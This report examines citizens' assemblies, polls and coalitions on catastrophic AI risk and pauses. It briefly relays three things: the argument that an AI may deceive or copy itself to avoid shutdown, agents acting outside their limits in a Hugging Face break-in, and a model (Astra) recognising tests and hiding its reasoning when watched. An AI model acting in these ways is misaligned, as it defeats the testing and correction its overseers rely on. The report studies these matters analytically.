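None of these comparisons isolates catastrophic risk. A poll that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June comes closer to doing so. Job displacement, loss of human control over advanced AI and misuse were among respondents' most common fears, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". People in advanced economies were generally the most pessimistic, and the United States and Canada had the highest net share of negative views. These views were about AI's effect on society as a whole, so they do not show that Americans and Canadians were the most afraid of losing control.

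The regional figures in the Global Dialogues need particular care because of who answers. In the eighth round, 67% of participants were under 35, most were urban, and 98% encountered AI at least weekly. A farmer in rural Kenya without reliable internet access could not have taken part, so the finding that 80% of participants in sub-Saharan Africa expect to benefit comes from a select group. Age and sex quotas don't solve this. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* compared an American Prolific sample with a nationally representative one in 2024 and found substantial differences in attitudes to AI, even though the Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex.

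The Collective Intelligence Project is open about these limits and publishes an index of how well each round represents the world, on which 1 is a perfect match. The rounds average 0.99 for gender, 0.71 for age and 0.63 for urban-rural balance. The index also shows that weighting by country and by urban or rural residence would reduce about 1,000 answers to an effective sample of only 102. By the formula for opinion polls, the margin of error would grow from 3 points to about 10. The 75% support for international coordination would still be a clear majority, but most gaps between regions would be too small to distinguish from sampling error.

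### How far these exercises are deliberation

The 2023 exercise falls well short of Weinberg's conditions for deliberation, which include relevant information and an equal voice. Participants had no briefing beyond the statements, they voted alone, and the most active had the most influence. Salganik and Levy designed All Our Ideas to show results on a separate screen so that voters would not copy one another's opinions. Members of a citizens' assembly, by contrast, are supposed to influence one another by giving reasons.

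Unlike an ordinary poll, a wiki survey lets participants respond to ideas that other participants contributed, which is why Salganik and Levy compare it to a focus group. But the only conversation in the 2023 exercise was a meeting between six participants and OpenAI. The organisers found the six by contacting the first few people who had expressed interest, so the group cannot represent the other 994 participants.

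The Global Dialogues go a little further, since participants write reasons and vote on other people's. In *Democracy and AI*, the project claims that they produce "considered judgments after exposure to tradeoffs, disagreement, and collective reasoning". That is hard to believe for most questions, because the pilot had forty, and even a 60-minute session, the longest the project describes, leaves an average of 90 seconds for each. The published findings also don't compare people's answers before and after they read other opinions, as a Deliberative Poll would, so they don't show whether exposure to disagreement changed anything.

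For *Initiating the Global AI Dialogues*, Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues (2025) brought people together in Nigeria, Japan and Germany in 2024 to discuss a desirable future for generative AI in education, public services or the arts. The dialogues lasted three and a half or six hours, which gave participants time to respond to one another, but they took place in only three countries and covered subjects far from catastrophic risk.

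Cost explains much of the difference. The Collective Intelligence Project puts an in-person Deliberative Poll at $1–2 million and a global assembly at more than $10 million, and says its pilot was 10 to 100 times cheaper. At that price, it can repeat the same questions every few months in dozens of countries, which no assembly can do. Proposals to consult people worldwide through chatbots would keep the low cost and add some back-and-forth, but participants would talk to a machine instead of someone who might disagree.

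## When a distant catastrophe is on the agenda

Few of the AI forums held since 2023 raised catastrophic AI risk with participants, and even fewer let them choose a pause. The table below lists the main forums by date. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes and transcribes the one forum new to this report, an inquiry by the Canadian group Project Save the World. The entry for the 2023 exercise with OpenAI is based on the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023). "Not described" means the organisers' account does not mention the item.

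| Convener and date | Question (paraphrased) | Catastrophic risk in the briefing? | Pause or ban on offer? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project with OpenAI, June 2023 | What must people make sure of to keep AI safe for the public? | No briefing, but ten statements on "advanced AI" in the pool | No, organisers removed a statement against all AI | Advanced AI sixth of 15 categories |
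| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | Which principles should AI follow? | Not described | No | A model trained on the public's principles |
| Meta with Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, October 2023 | Which principles should guide chatbots? | Not in the survey | No | Conditions on memory, limits on romance |
| US Public Assembly, October 2023 | How should society assess risk and assign blame for harm? | Not described | Not described | Developers and deployers accountable |
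| Belgian EU presidency, 2024 | How do you see AI developing in Europe? | No, demonstrations of 15 applications | Members wrote their own text and did not ask for one | Nine messages, one on global agreements |
| Collective Intelligence Project, Global Dialogues, from 2024 | Trust, agents, jobs and other subjects | Not described | Not in the published findings | Over 75% for international coordination |
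| Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, October 2025 | Which proposals in the Colorado AI Act do you support? | Not described | Not described | Ratings of the proposals |
| Project Save the World, from October 2025 | Does AI pose a serious threat to humanity? | Yes | Yes, the moderator raised it | Pause ideal but "unrealistic"; global regulation |
| EPFL AI Center, November 2025 | What do you expect and fear from AI? | In the survey beforehand, not in the hearings as described | Members wrote their own text and did not ask for one | 20 proposals, including a federal AI office |
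| Six companies with Stanford CDDRL, November 2025 | How should people use AI agents? | Not described | No | Agents for low-risk tasks, safeguards for others |
| University of Edinburgh, spring 2026 | How should governments build trust in AI? | Not described | Not described | Skills, infrastructure, rules on health data |

### What silence about extinction can show

Only three of the eleven forums clearly put AI escaping human control before participants. They were the exercise with OpenAI, the Project Save the World inquiry and the Swiss assembly, whose members had all answered a survey that asked about uncontrollable AI. If a forum's results do not mention extinction, that silence is evidence only to the extent that worried people would have spoken up. The reasoning fits in a ratio:

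weight of silence = chance of silence if members care about catastrophe ÷ chance of silence if they don't

The Colorado poll concerned software that makes predictions about workers, patients and tenants. Participants would probably have said nothing about extinction whether or not it worried them, so their silence is little evidence of their views on it.

The Swiss and Belgian members chose most of their own themes, so their silence about extinction is some evidence that they did not care about it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group that cared would mention extinction half the time and a group that did not would mention it a tenth of the time. Silence would then be about 0.56 times as likely (0.5 ÷ 0.9) from a group that cared as from one that did not. A reader who started at 50% that the members cared would end at about 36%. The change should be smaller if the speakers and demonstrations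 steered members towards everyday uses.

As of autumn 2026, no government, university or company seems to have asked randomly chosen members of the public how fast the most advanced AI should develop, whether anyone should build superintelligence, or what chance of catastrophe would be acceptable. But the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI laboratories and national governments. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to deciding how much risk a society will bear for the sake of what it values. Such decisions call for reflection and seldom for quick technical diagnosis, so an assembly's slowness becomes an advantage.

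### Five weeks with Project Save the World

The closest thing to a direct test is the Project Save the World inquiry, which began in late October 2025. Fifteen people paid to join and promised to study articles and videos before each of five weekly sessions. Eight took part in the last session, which the group filmed and published. They were three Russian emigrants, two Californians, an Australian, an Indian and a Canadian. The organisers would have preferred to select participants by lot but could not.

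Several of the eight had probably thought about catastrophe long before they signed up. Two of the Russians had emigrated rather than fight in Ukraine, and the Indian member had walked across 51 countries to promote peace. The group shows what alarmed people recommend when they have to agree on a text, but it tells us little about the wider public.

Metta Spencer, the moderator, read out a list of questions and checked whether the group agreed on each. The main one was whether AI poses a serious threat to humanity beyond the problems the internet already causes. Everyone saw some danger. Alexey Prokhorenko, an interpreter, said even a 2% or 5% risk was unacceptable. Marilyn Krieger, who studies wild cats, thought the danger depended on how people design and use AI. Neither she nor the climate scientist Brian von Herzen thought loss of control was inherent in the present design. Spencer looked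 for nods and declared a consensus.

Spencer's second question was whether people need to act now to keep AI from getting out of control, and the answers were mixed. She came back to the subject after unemployment, inequality and deepfakes, and called it "the biggest Biggie of all". She explained at length the argument that a machine given a goal will work out that it cannot reach the goal if people switch it off, so it may deceive them or copy itself to stay running. She attributed this reasoning to Hinton, Bengio and other well-known researchers, and mentioned the book that Soares presented at Harvard. She said she was not arguing for the position, but there was no expert in the session to argue against it.

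Rose Dyson, a Canadian scholar of media violence, answered that people should be very worried, and complained in the same answer that data centres were taking water and energy that people need. Spencer thanked her and said she should have included that earlier. The first of the group's nine recommendations was about data centres. Dyson raised a present harm that the agenda had missed in response to a question about extinction. This is the opposite of what critics of the extinction warnings predict, though it is only one remark by one person.

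Spencer then asked about a pause, which she had left off her list because she thought many of its supporters had given up hope. The members were divided:

- Dyson did not believe the group's recommendations could work without a pause.
- Nitin Sonawane, the Indian peace campaigner, wanted to rethink how to pause for a while.
- Prokhorenko thought a pause might be needed but doubted that everyone would observe it.
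- Krieger did not know whether it was possible and preferred restrictions before release.
- Von Herzen said nobody would get Chinese companies to pause.
- Konstantin Samoilov, a former energy executive, called it useless, because demand would drive the work into the shadows.

The other two, Bill Leikam and Leon Kosals, did not say in that exchange whether they wanted a pause, although Kosals had earlier complained that experts who say "stop" cannot suggest a feasible way to do it.

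Spencer proposed that a committee turn the discussion into a document. Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations* (2026) presents the result as a consensus. It says that ideally the world would pause AI development until designers can make AI prioritise human wellbeing, but that this is "unrealistic" for practical and economic reasons, given how fast people are putting AI to use. This is a fair average of the views in the final session, but it does not convey Samoilov's view that a pause would be useless in itself. The document also reports that members disagreed on whether companies should publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone run the model).

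The members did call for global regulation. They wanted an international agreement on "red lines" that AI must not cross, as a group at the UN had proposed in 2025, with monitoring and penalties that the International Court of Justice might authorise. They also wanted a Global Citizens AI Assembly, chosen by lot, to prescribe solutions and check that companies and countries obey the rules. The assembly was largely Spencer's idea. She proposed it during the final session, though she remarked that as moderator she should not, and several members then agreed to it.

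A court with power over AI companies and a standing assembly of all humanity are hardly more realistic than a pause, so the members would have dropped them too if feasibility had been their only test. Some may have thought a pause would do harm by handing the lead to less careful developers, while a failed global assembly would only be a disappointment. Members weren't surveyed before or after the inquiry, so it can't show whether five weeks of study made anyone more worried or more willing to accept a pause.

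### Climate assemblies and polls

Organisers have far more experience of asking randomly chosen citizens about climate change, another severe danger whose worst effects lie years ahead. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought together 150 people in 2019 and 2020. The government asked them how to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a spirit of social justice, and they produced 149 proposals. In 2020, the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK considered how Britain should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Among other measures, they backed ending the sale of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars between 2030 and 2035.

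In both countries, politicians had already decided that the danger was serious and had set a target. Members argued about which measures were fair, quick and affordable, and did not have to choose between preventing climate disaster and, say, reducing hospital waiting times. These assemblies are evidence that ordinary people will accept demanding measures against a remote danger once they are asked to meet a target. They are weaker evidence of how much priority the same people would have given the danger unprompted.

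In Stanford's 2021 national online Deliberative Poll on climate and energy, nearly a thousand Americans discussed a long list of proposals rather than starting from a fixed task. Stanford CDDRL's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024) reports that most Americans are open to proactive measures when they can discuss climate change substantively.

A later poll in the same series brought together 430 first-time voters in Washington on 19–22 July 2024, with another 250 as a control group. According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2024), the organisers chose the subjects based on a national survey in May of what mattered most to young voters. One subject was energy and the environment, and another combined AI with the economy and taxes. Policy experts from both parties vetted the briefing booklet, which gave arguments for and against each proposal.

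After the weekend, the young voters overwhelmingly supported reaching net zero by 2050, spending more public money on clean energy and building new kinds of nuclear power station. But opposition to a ban on selling new petrol and diesel cars rose from 45% to 59%. Opposition to restrictions on energy use also rose, and support for American energy independence grew among Republicans, Democrats and independents. Stanford CDDRL's announcement gives the changes among participants without subtracting the control group's changes, although a 14-point rise is large for a sample of that size.

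The young Americans and the British assembly members both wanted net zero by 2050, but they disagreed about cars. National attitudes to driving must account for some of the difference, but the different tasks they were given may too. The British had to find measures that added up to the target, so rejecting a ban on petrol cars meant finding other emissions cuts. The Americans rated each proposal separately, so they could approve of the goal while rejecting one of the main ways to reach it.

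The same could happen with AI. If a Deliberative Poll asked Marta, the invented accountant, whether governments should keep the chance of losing control of AI close to zero, she would probably say yes. If it then asked about a pause that might delay a cancer treatment, she could say no, and the questionnaire would not require her to reconcile the two answers. An assembly that had to choose measures to meet the goal would make her face the trade-off.

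The AI results that Stanford CDDRL highlights from the youth poll concern present harms. Support for a federal role in preventing the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6% to 54.5%, while support for several costly economic policies fell. Nathanael Fast of the University of Southern California, a partner in the project, said in the announcement that the students strongly believed government should play a key role in AI safety. However, Fast and Liu later reported in *Youth and Technology* that the participants valued personal freedom and were sceptical of restrictive measures on social media and AI. Both may be true, since a rule against selling biased software restricts companies, while limits on what young people can do online restrict the participants themselves. A pause would restrict companies first, but it would also affect users by delaying new products.

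### Speaking for people not yet born

A ban on petrol cars costs drivers money now and mostly benefits people later, some of them not yet born. Deliberation might make people more willing to pay because someone in the discussion can speak up for future people. The political scientists Michael MacKenzie and Didier Caluwaerts tested this with climate policies in *Paying for the Future* and found that people who deliberated became more willing to support policies with near-term costs and long-term benefits.

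In Japan's Future Design experiments, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues ask some participants to imagine that they already live several decades from now and to argue on behalf of that generation. In the town of Yahaba, some residents discussed local policy as themselves and others as people living in 2060. The 2060 groups tended to put difficult long-term projects ahead of immediate needs. In a laboratory game with money at stake, each group could take more for itself or leave more for the groups that followed. Participants chose the sustainable option about twice as often when one member of the group represented the future.

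The method works partly because the imagined people would be alive and could complain. A participant playing a resident of Yahaba in 2060 can say that the water pipes are leaking. If AI had caused human extinction, there would be nobody in 2060 to play, and participants would have to argue more abstractly, on behalf of people who never came to exist. Permanent loss of control is easier to act out, because a participant could play someone living under a system that no one can switch off.

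Concern for future people could also reduce support for a pause. A participant speaking for people in 2060 might ask why an earlier generation had delayed medicines that AI could have found. Many warnings about AI also no longer depend on concern for future people. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. If he is right, most of the people at risk are already alive, and forum participants would not need to speak for future generations to argue for caution.

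### Group polarisation

Discussion can also make a group more extreme. Psychologists have found since the 1960s that people who lean the same way often move further in that direction after talking among themselves. They hear more arguments for the side most of them already favour, and they don't want to seem less committed than the rest. A forum of people mildly worried about AI might therefore end up alarmed, and a forum of mild optimists might dismiss the danger.

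If this happened throughout a Deliberative Poll, majorities would usually grow. Stanford CDDRL's published results from the youth poll allow a rough check.

| Position | Before | After | Did the initial majority grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions who are not in prison | 61% | 80% | Yes |
| Keep the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law | 52% | 72% | Yes |
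| Oppose a national ban on medication abortion | 78% | 80% | Slightly |
| Pay public college tuition for those who can't afford it | 66% | 56% | No, it shrank |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 62% | 48% | No, it disappeared |
| Prevent the sale or use of biased algorithms | 48.6% | 54.5% | No majority at the start |
| Oppose a ban on new petrol and diesel cars | 45% | 59% | No majority at the start |

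Discussion reinforced some majorities and broke up others, so polarisation cannot fully explain the results. This evidence is limited because the organisers selected these results as notable, and because polarisation happens within each small group, where a national minority view may be the majority. The format is also designed to prevent polarisation by giving every group the arguments on both sides. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024), the software that ran the small groups in Meta's 2023 forum also intervened if people were uncivil.

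*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that when people expressed support for a position during discussion, the group's opinion tended to shift toward it afterwards. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons, but not when their arguments were new. If the same holds for AI, a well-reasoned case about extinction would win over more people than a merely startling one. Leaving the risk off the agenda would also have lasting effects, because participants would not hear the support that might have moved them. However, the link is a correlation, and people may voice support because the group is already moving in that direction.

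Members of the Project Save the World inquiry did not all end up at the most alarmed position, although the conditions seemed to favour polarisation: everybody was worried at the start, the reading leaned towards prominent pessimists, and the moderator wanted agreement. Their final text rejected the pause that the most alarmed people in the debate demand. Kestin and Soares found that a Harvard audience that already took extinction seriously raised its estimates of the risk after one evening, but attendees listened to a speaker instead of deliberating with one another.

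### Information, expert disagreement and the appeal of practical measures

Information about AI can raise or lower concern about catastrophe, depending on its content. The Belgian and Swiss members became more favourable to AI, but no one has described either group being briefed on loss of control. It is therefore unclear whether a balanced briefing on extinction would calm people or frighten them.

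Some evidence suggests that support for caution survives hearing the other side. In February 2024, researchers asked 3,610 registered American voters to evaluate arguments for and against proposals to regulate AI. Majorities found many of the opposing arguments convincing, such as that regulation stifles innovation or that international agencies may abuse their power. According to The Fulcrum, larger majorities of both Republicans and Democrats found the supporting arguments convincing. Large majorities in both parties also favoured strong federal and international agencies. The proposals dealt with deepfakes, biased decisions and other potential harms. Respondents also answered alone, so nobody could question a weak argument.

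Expert disagreement adds a difficulty that a balanced briefing cannot remove. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, and in 2023 the median AI researcher put it at 5%, while other experts call the idea imaginary. A juror might conclude from this disagreement that the danger is speculative and return to deepfakes. But a juror who gave equal weight to one witness's estimate of 15% and another's of zero would arrive at 7.5%, more than the 2–5% that Prokhorenko already found unacceptable. Kosals treated uncertainty as an additional problem because the group could not identify the "parameters of the threat." Both men were already alarmed, and no forum has tested whether expert disagreement would make undecided people more or less concerned.

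People who disagree about catastrophic AI risk differ in their reasoning as well as in the probability they assign to it. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the arguments of people who speak publicly about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Six speakers argued against complacency because it delays safety work and a superintelligence that escaped control would leave no second chance. Another speaker said that speculation about a machine uprising obscures present harms, and others attributed the fear to culture or to anxiety about status. An organiser who invited only one pessimist and one optimist would leave out most of these arguments. A juror who heard that extinction fears are really about status would also have no way to weigh that against a technical claim about machines resisting shutdown.

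Experts agree more when the question is broader than extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that, even with practical safeguards, the chances of catastrophe their panel gave for several AI risks would be unacceptable under most risk-governance frameworks. Their definition of catastrophe includes financial losses, so an organiser who used it would probably get a calmer discussion than one who asked about "extinction", but would learn less about how people weigh extinction.

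People may also prioritise dangers they can do something about, which would push a forum towards present harms, as may have happened in the Swiss assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project applied the same preference when it removed the statement against all AI. The Project Save the World recommendations are evidence against a simple version of this idea, since the members called a pause unrealistic but still recommended new global institutions. People seem to judge whether a proposal is practical partly by whether they like it.

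### Where the climate comparison fails

Scientists agree almost universally that human emissions are warming the planet, so organisers of climate assemblies could brief members on the cause and move on to remedies, as the French and British assemblies did. But AI researchers are divided over the risk of extinction, so an organiser who set a target for reducing it would be taking a side. If the organiser left the question open, the assembly would have to spend much of its time on whether the danger exists, and members might have only a day left to discuss what to do about it.

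Climate dangers are also easier to picture, because many assembly members will have lived through a heatwave or a flood and can imagine a worse one. Nobody has experienced permanent loss of control to a machine, so members would have to rely on an argument or on films. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gives them a real case of AI agents acting outside their limits, and it persuaded some listeners in the Engagious focus groups. But Hugging Face recovered, and people can't learn from experience of a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

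Emissions can also be measured. France could ask for a 40% cut because a tonne of carbon dioxide is an agreed unit, and a country that achieves half of its target has still done some good. There is no agreed unit for the danger from AI. Von Herzen came close to suggesting a proxy when he told the inquiry that large training runs use gigawatts of power and that satellites could detect the heat. An assembly could debate a limit on electricity for training, but members would first have to believe that less electricity means less risk, which might stop being true if training became more efficient.

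Warnings about AI also involve a shorter timetable than climate policy. A target of net zero by 2050 leaves decades to hold assemblies, pass laws and revise them. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that what people do over the next year will have great consequences, according to Common Dreams, and the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, saying it could not wait until 2027. Nobody knows whether these warnings are right, but if they are, an assembly that took about nine months to produce its proposals, as France's convention did, could report after the most important decisions had been made.

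A dispute over genetic engineering in Cambridge, Massachusetts, may be a better precedent than climate. In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which moves genes from one species into another. According to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026), the mayor feared a plague, and scientists argued publicly on both sides. The city set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, made up of residents including a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board decided not to stop the research and proposed safeguards much like those scientists had recommended after their 1975 conference at Asilomar in California.

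As with AI, experts disagreed about a catastrophe that nobody had experienced. The residents could have recommended a ban, and they had no reason to dismiss one as impractical because the city had authority over the building. Observer credits the city's clear rules with attracting the local biotechnology industry, though having Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology nearby must have helped too. The residents' choice suggests that ordinary people who take a feared technology seriously may still prefer safeguards to a ban. But scientists could tell them which safeguards to use, such as sealed rooms and weakened bacteria, whereas many of the people most worried about superintelligence say that nobody yet knows how to contain it.

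## What the findings mean for joining the two agendas

Some people want the public to have a say in how companies build AI and how governments regulate it, called here the participatory agenda. Others pursue the existential-security agenda, which aims above all to lower the chance of human extinction or irreversible loss of control, possibly with measures such as a pause. During 2026 several writers and organisations tried to join the two. Some want a citizens' assembly to help slow the race to build more powerful AI, and others want organisations with different priorities to campaign for a shared list of rules.

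### A citizens' assembly as a witness

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk also backed the call. Eleven days later, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, explained why the race would continue anyway. They describe a race among American labs inside a larger race between the United States and China. Labs and officials who oppose binding rules at home argue that a slowdown would let China win, so ending the international race would remove the main excuse for the domestic one.

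Landemore and Tang think the AI race is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe such races. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by racing whatever the others do, so only an outside power can stop them. In the stag hunt, which comes from a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag that would feed them for days, but only if all of them stay at their posts. Each hunter could instead leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter leaves only after losing faith in the others. The stag stands for a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare for the lead that one lab or country can gain by racing on.

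A little arithmetic shows why willing labs might still race. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth *S* to a lab, racing is worth *H*, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth nothing. If *p* is the chance that all the others slow down too, the lab should slow down when

*p* × *S* > *H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ *S*.

With invented values of 4 for the slowdown and 3 for racing, a lab slows down only if *p* exceeds 75%. Suppose each of six labs thinks every rival is 90% likely to keep its word. The chance that all five rivals do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so every lab races even though all six would prefer a joint slowdown. If inspections raised confidence in each rival to 98%, the chance would be about 90%, and all six would slow down without being forced.

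Landemore and Tang therefore want assurance instead of coercion, which they say requires verification and a witness every player finds credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which is a start on verification. But the labs bring in these evaluators and define the risk thresholds, so a rival lab has little reason to trust the verdict, and a rival government has less. Landemore and Tang propose their independent global citizens' assembly as the witness. Its members could not inspect a model themselves, but they could question the evaluators in public and say whether the thresholds were strict enough.

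The argument fails if racing alone is worth more than slowing down together. If the value of a solitary lead rises from 3 to 5, a lab that is certain its rivals will hold back has the strongest possible reason to cheat. A trustworthy witness would then make matters worse by confirming to that lab that its rivals were holding back. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader, but this answers the objection only for players who believe the danger is real.

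The governments' reactions in September suggest that they see no gain in cooperating on AI risk, or at least won't say that they do. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an article by the participation group Eumans, collects the responses. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and China's foreign ministry warned against fearmongering and "vicious competition". Amodei wrote that the democracies' labs could not slow down by more than America's lead over China. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes an official of the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, as saying "We need to win this SI race absolutely", where SI stands for superintelligence. These statements may reflect a loss of trust that others would cooperate, or a belief that cooperation would achieve nothing.

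The threat of government action further complicates the domestic race. According to Eunews, the White House adviser David Sacks told the labs they were free to slow down by themselves. But Austin reports that Trump had threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried. The voluntary accord that Trump and the companies' leaders signed on 29 September lets the companies meet to set safety standards, which looks like permission to coordinate. Austin points out that the administration could still use competition law against any coordination it dislikes. A citizens' assembly could vouch for the labs to one another, but it could not protect them from prosecution.

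### A consultation in three tiers and a citizens' track

The idea of a global assembly on AI predates this year's alarm. Landemore (2023) argued, in a proposal with Tang and Andrew Sorota, that government agencies for AI would not be enough without a global and democratic process. Patel and Wilson (March 2025) made a similar case in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* and noted that organisers were already setting up such an assembly, though its first subject would be climate.

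By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be time for a global assembly. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes starting with the quickest method and replacing its results as slower methods produce theirs. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini would first ask hundreds of millions of users what they want from AI, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution" within months. People would then test and correct the draft in live online deliberations moderated by AI systems. National assemblies and referendums would come last and feed into a global assembly, convened by the United Nations, that could ratify, amend or replace the text.

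Landemore acknowledges weaknesses in the chatbot consultation. Its users would not represent humanity, and the companies that control the models have an interest in the result. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme, for instance more secular or individualist. There would also be no court to enforce the finished constitution. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained weight over decades because ignoring it damaged governments' reputations. A document of that kind could shape what people expect of AI companies, but it would be little use against a danger that arrives within a year or two.

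In the same essay, Landemore makes the sharpest criticism of the existential-security agenda by someone who wants to work with it. She calls "doomism" and anxiety about competitiveness "terrible organizing principles", because people respond to a positive story they helped to write. She also says world leaders need to protect people from extinction, so she objects to how the agenda tries to bring people together, not to the claim that the danger exists. Message tests that favour opening with jobs and children partly support her view.

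But organisers who avoid making doom the theme of a forum may also leave it out of the discussion. Landemore suggests asking people what they want AI to do for them, "if anything", what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Someone afraid of extinction could answer that AI must never escape human control, and "if anything" leaves room for people who want no AI at all. None of her questions concerns how fast companies should develop AI, although she and Tang devoted an essay to that a month later.

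The Citizens' Track on AI takes a slower route through existing diplomacy. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) describes a white paper that the university's researchers and their partners published on 6 July, as the UN opened its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to Davies's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, the white paper calls on leaders to create "docking points", places in official negotiations where delegates have to consider the conclusions of public deliberations. It also calls on funders to pay for local assemblies and for the staff who connect them to the negotiations, and on practitioners to share good briefing materials. In September the Citizens' Track held workshops, including one in San Francisco, to design a toolkit for community assemblies.

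Davies lists safety, human rights, sustainable development and the public interest among the things AI may fail to serve, but his summary does not single out catastrophe. Local organisers who use the toolkit will probably choose subjects close to home. The network could still be useful to people who worry about extinction, because they lack a way for ordinary people's conclusions to reach negotiators in many countries, and the network is building one. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) described another cheap option, an expert body with money to commission questions from existing assemblies, such as having a standing climate assembly consider AI's environmental impact. Such a body could also commission a question about loss of control.

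### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The broadest alliance so far is among organisations, not citizens. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 has 33 principles, according to the Future of Life Institute, which published a national poll alongside it. The declaration's website lists more than 40 supporting organisations. They include labour groups (the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA), religious groups (the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association), and Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign to stop or restrict the most powerful systems. Progressive Democrats of America also supports the declaration, as does the Institute for Family Studies, whose senior fellow Michael Toscano accused Silicon Valley of a "transhumanist project" against the family.

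The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* groups its principles under five headings: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility of AI companies. Several principles match what forum participants said without prompting from campaigners. Belgian panel members worried about monopolies, and Swiss assembly members urged people to keep human friends. The first heading also includes a principle called "No Superintelligence Race", which neither group discussed.

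Labour, faith and AI-safety groups could sign the same document partly because its principles are not ranked and signatories agree with "the spirit" of them. A teachers' union can care mostly about children and jobs, and Pause AI mostly about extinction, without either having to say what it would give up for the other's priorities. This is a sensible way to build a coalition, but it postpones the disagreement over priorities until a legislator has time for only one bill.

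The declaration has not yet brought in the people who organise public deliberation. None of the organisations on its website is among the roughly 30 that the Citizens' Track lists as supporters. This is partly because most of the declaration's supporters are American and most of the Citizens' Track's are not. Still, the labour and faith groups had to assume their members' views when speaking for them, and the Citizens' Track's partners know how to ask members what they think.

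### The policies one by one

Any alliance will have to agree on policies as well as principles. The table shows how the forums treated seven policies. "Not considered" means that no account of a forum describes participants discussing the policy.

| Policy | What the forums did | Which agenda wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Endorsed in part. Swiss members wanted an independent body to audit ethics, not dangerous capabilities | Both |
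| Human control | Endorsed by Swiss and Belgian members; oversight ranked top in the 2023 exercise with OpenAI | Both, with different meanings |
| Liability | Endorsed. The US Public Assembly held developers and deployers accountable for harm | Both, but mainly participatory |
| Licensing | Not considered. A statement on regulating AI "like nuclear weapons" lost two contests in three in 2023 | Mainly existential-security |
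| Limits on autonomy | Endorsed for everyday uses, such as agents that ask before risky actions. Belgian members accepted some military decisions by machines | Both |
| Pause | Considered once. Project Save the World called it ideal but "unrealistic" | Existential-security |
| Ban on superintelligence | Not considered | Existential-security; the declaration opposes a "superintelligence race" |

Forums endorsed the policies that both agendas want, but mostly did not consider licences, pauses and bans, which matter most to people worried about extinction. The findings therefore do not show that informed citizens reject these measures. The only clear reluctance came from eight volunteers, who objected more to the practical prospects of a pause than to the idea.

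Human control is both the easiest policy to agree on and the easiest to misunderstand. The declaration calls for people to have the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override" AI systems. A Belgian panellist who wanted doctors to have the last word on a diagnosis could accept that. So could a researcher who wants to be sure that people can switch off a system that resists, but the two would need very different laws.

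Independent testing looks like the best place to start. The Swiss members' audit body would need only a wider mandate to check for dangerous capabilities too, and a tester can look for bias and for hacking skills in the same model. But people who fear catastrophe doubt that tests will stay reliable. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers said they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. An alliance that wanted only testing would lose the people who fear catastrophe as soon as the tests stopped working.

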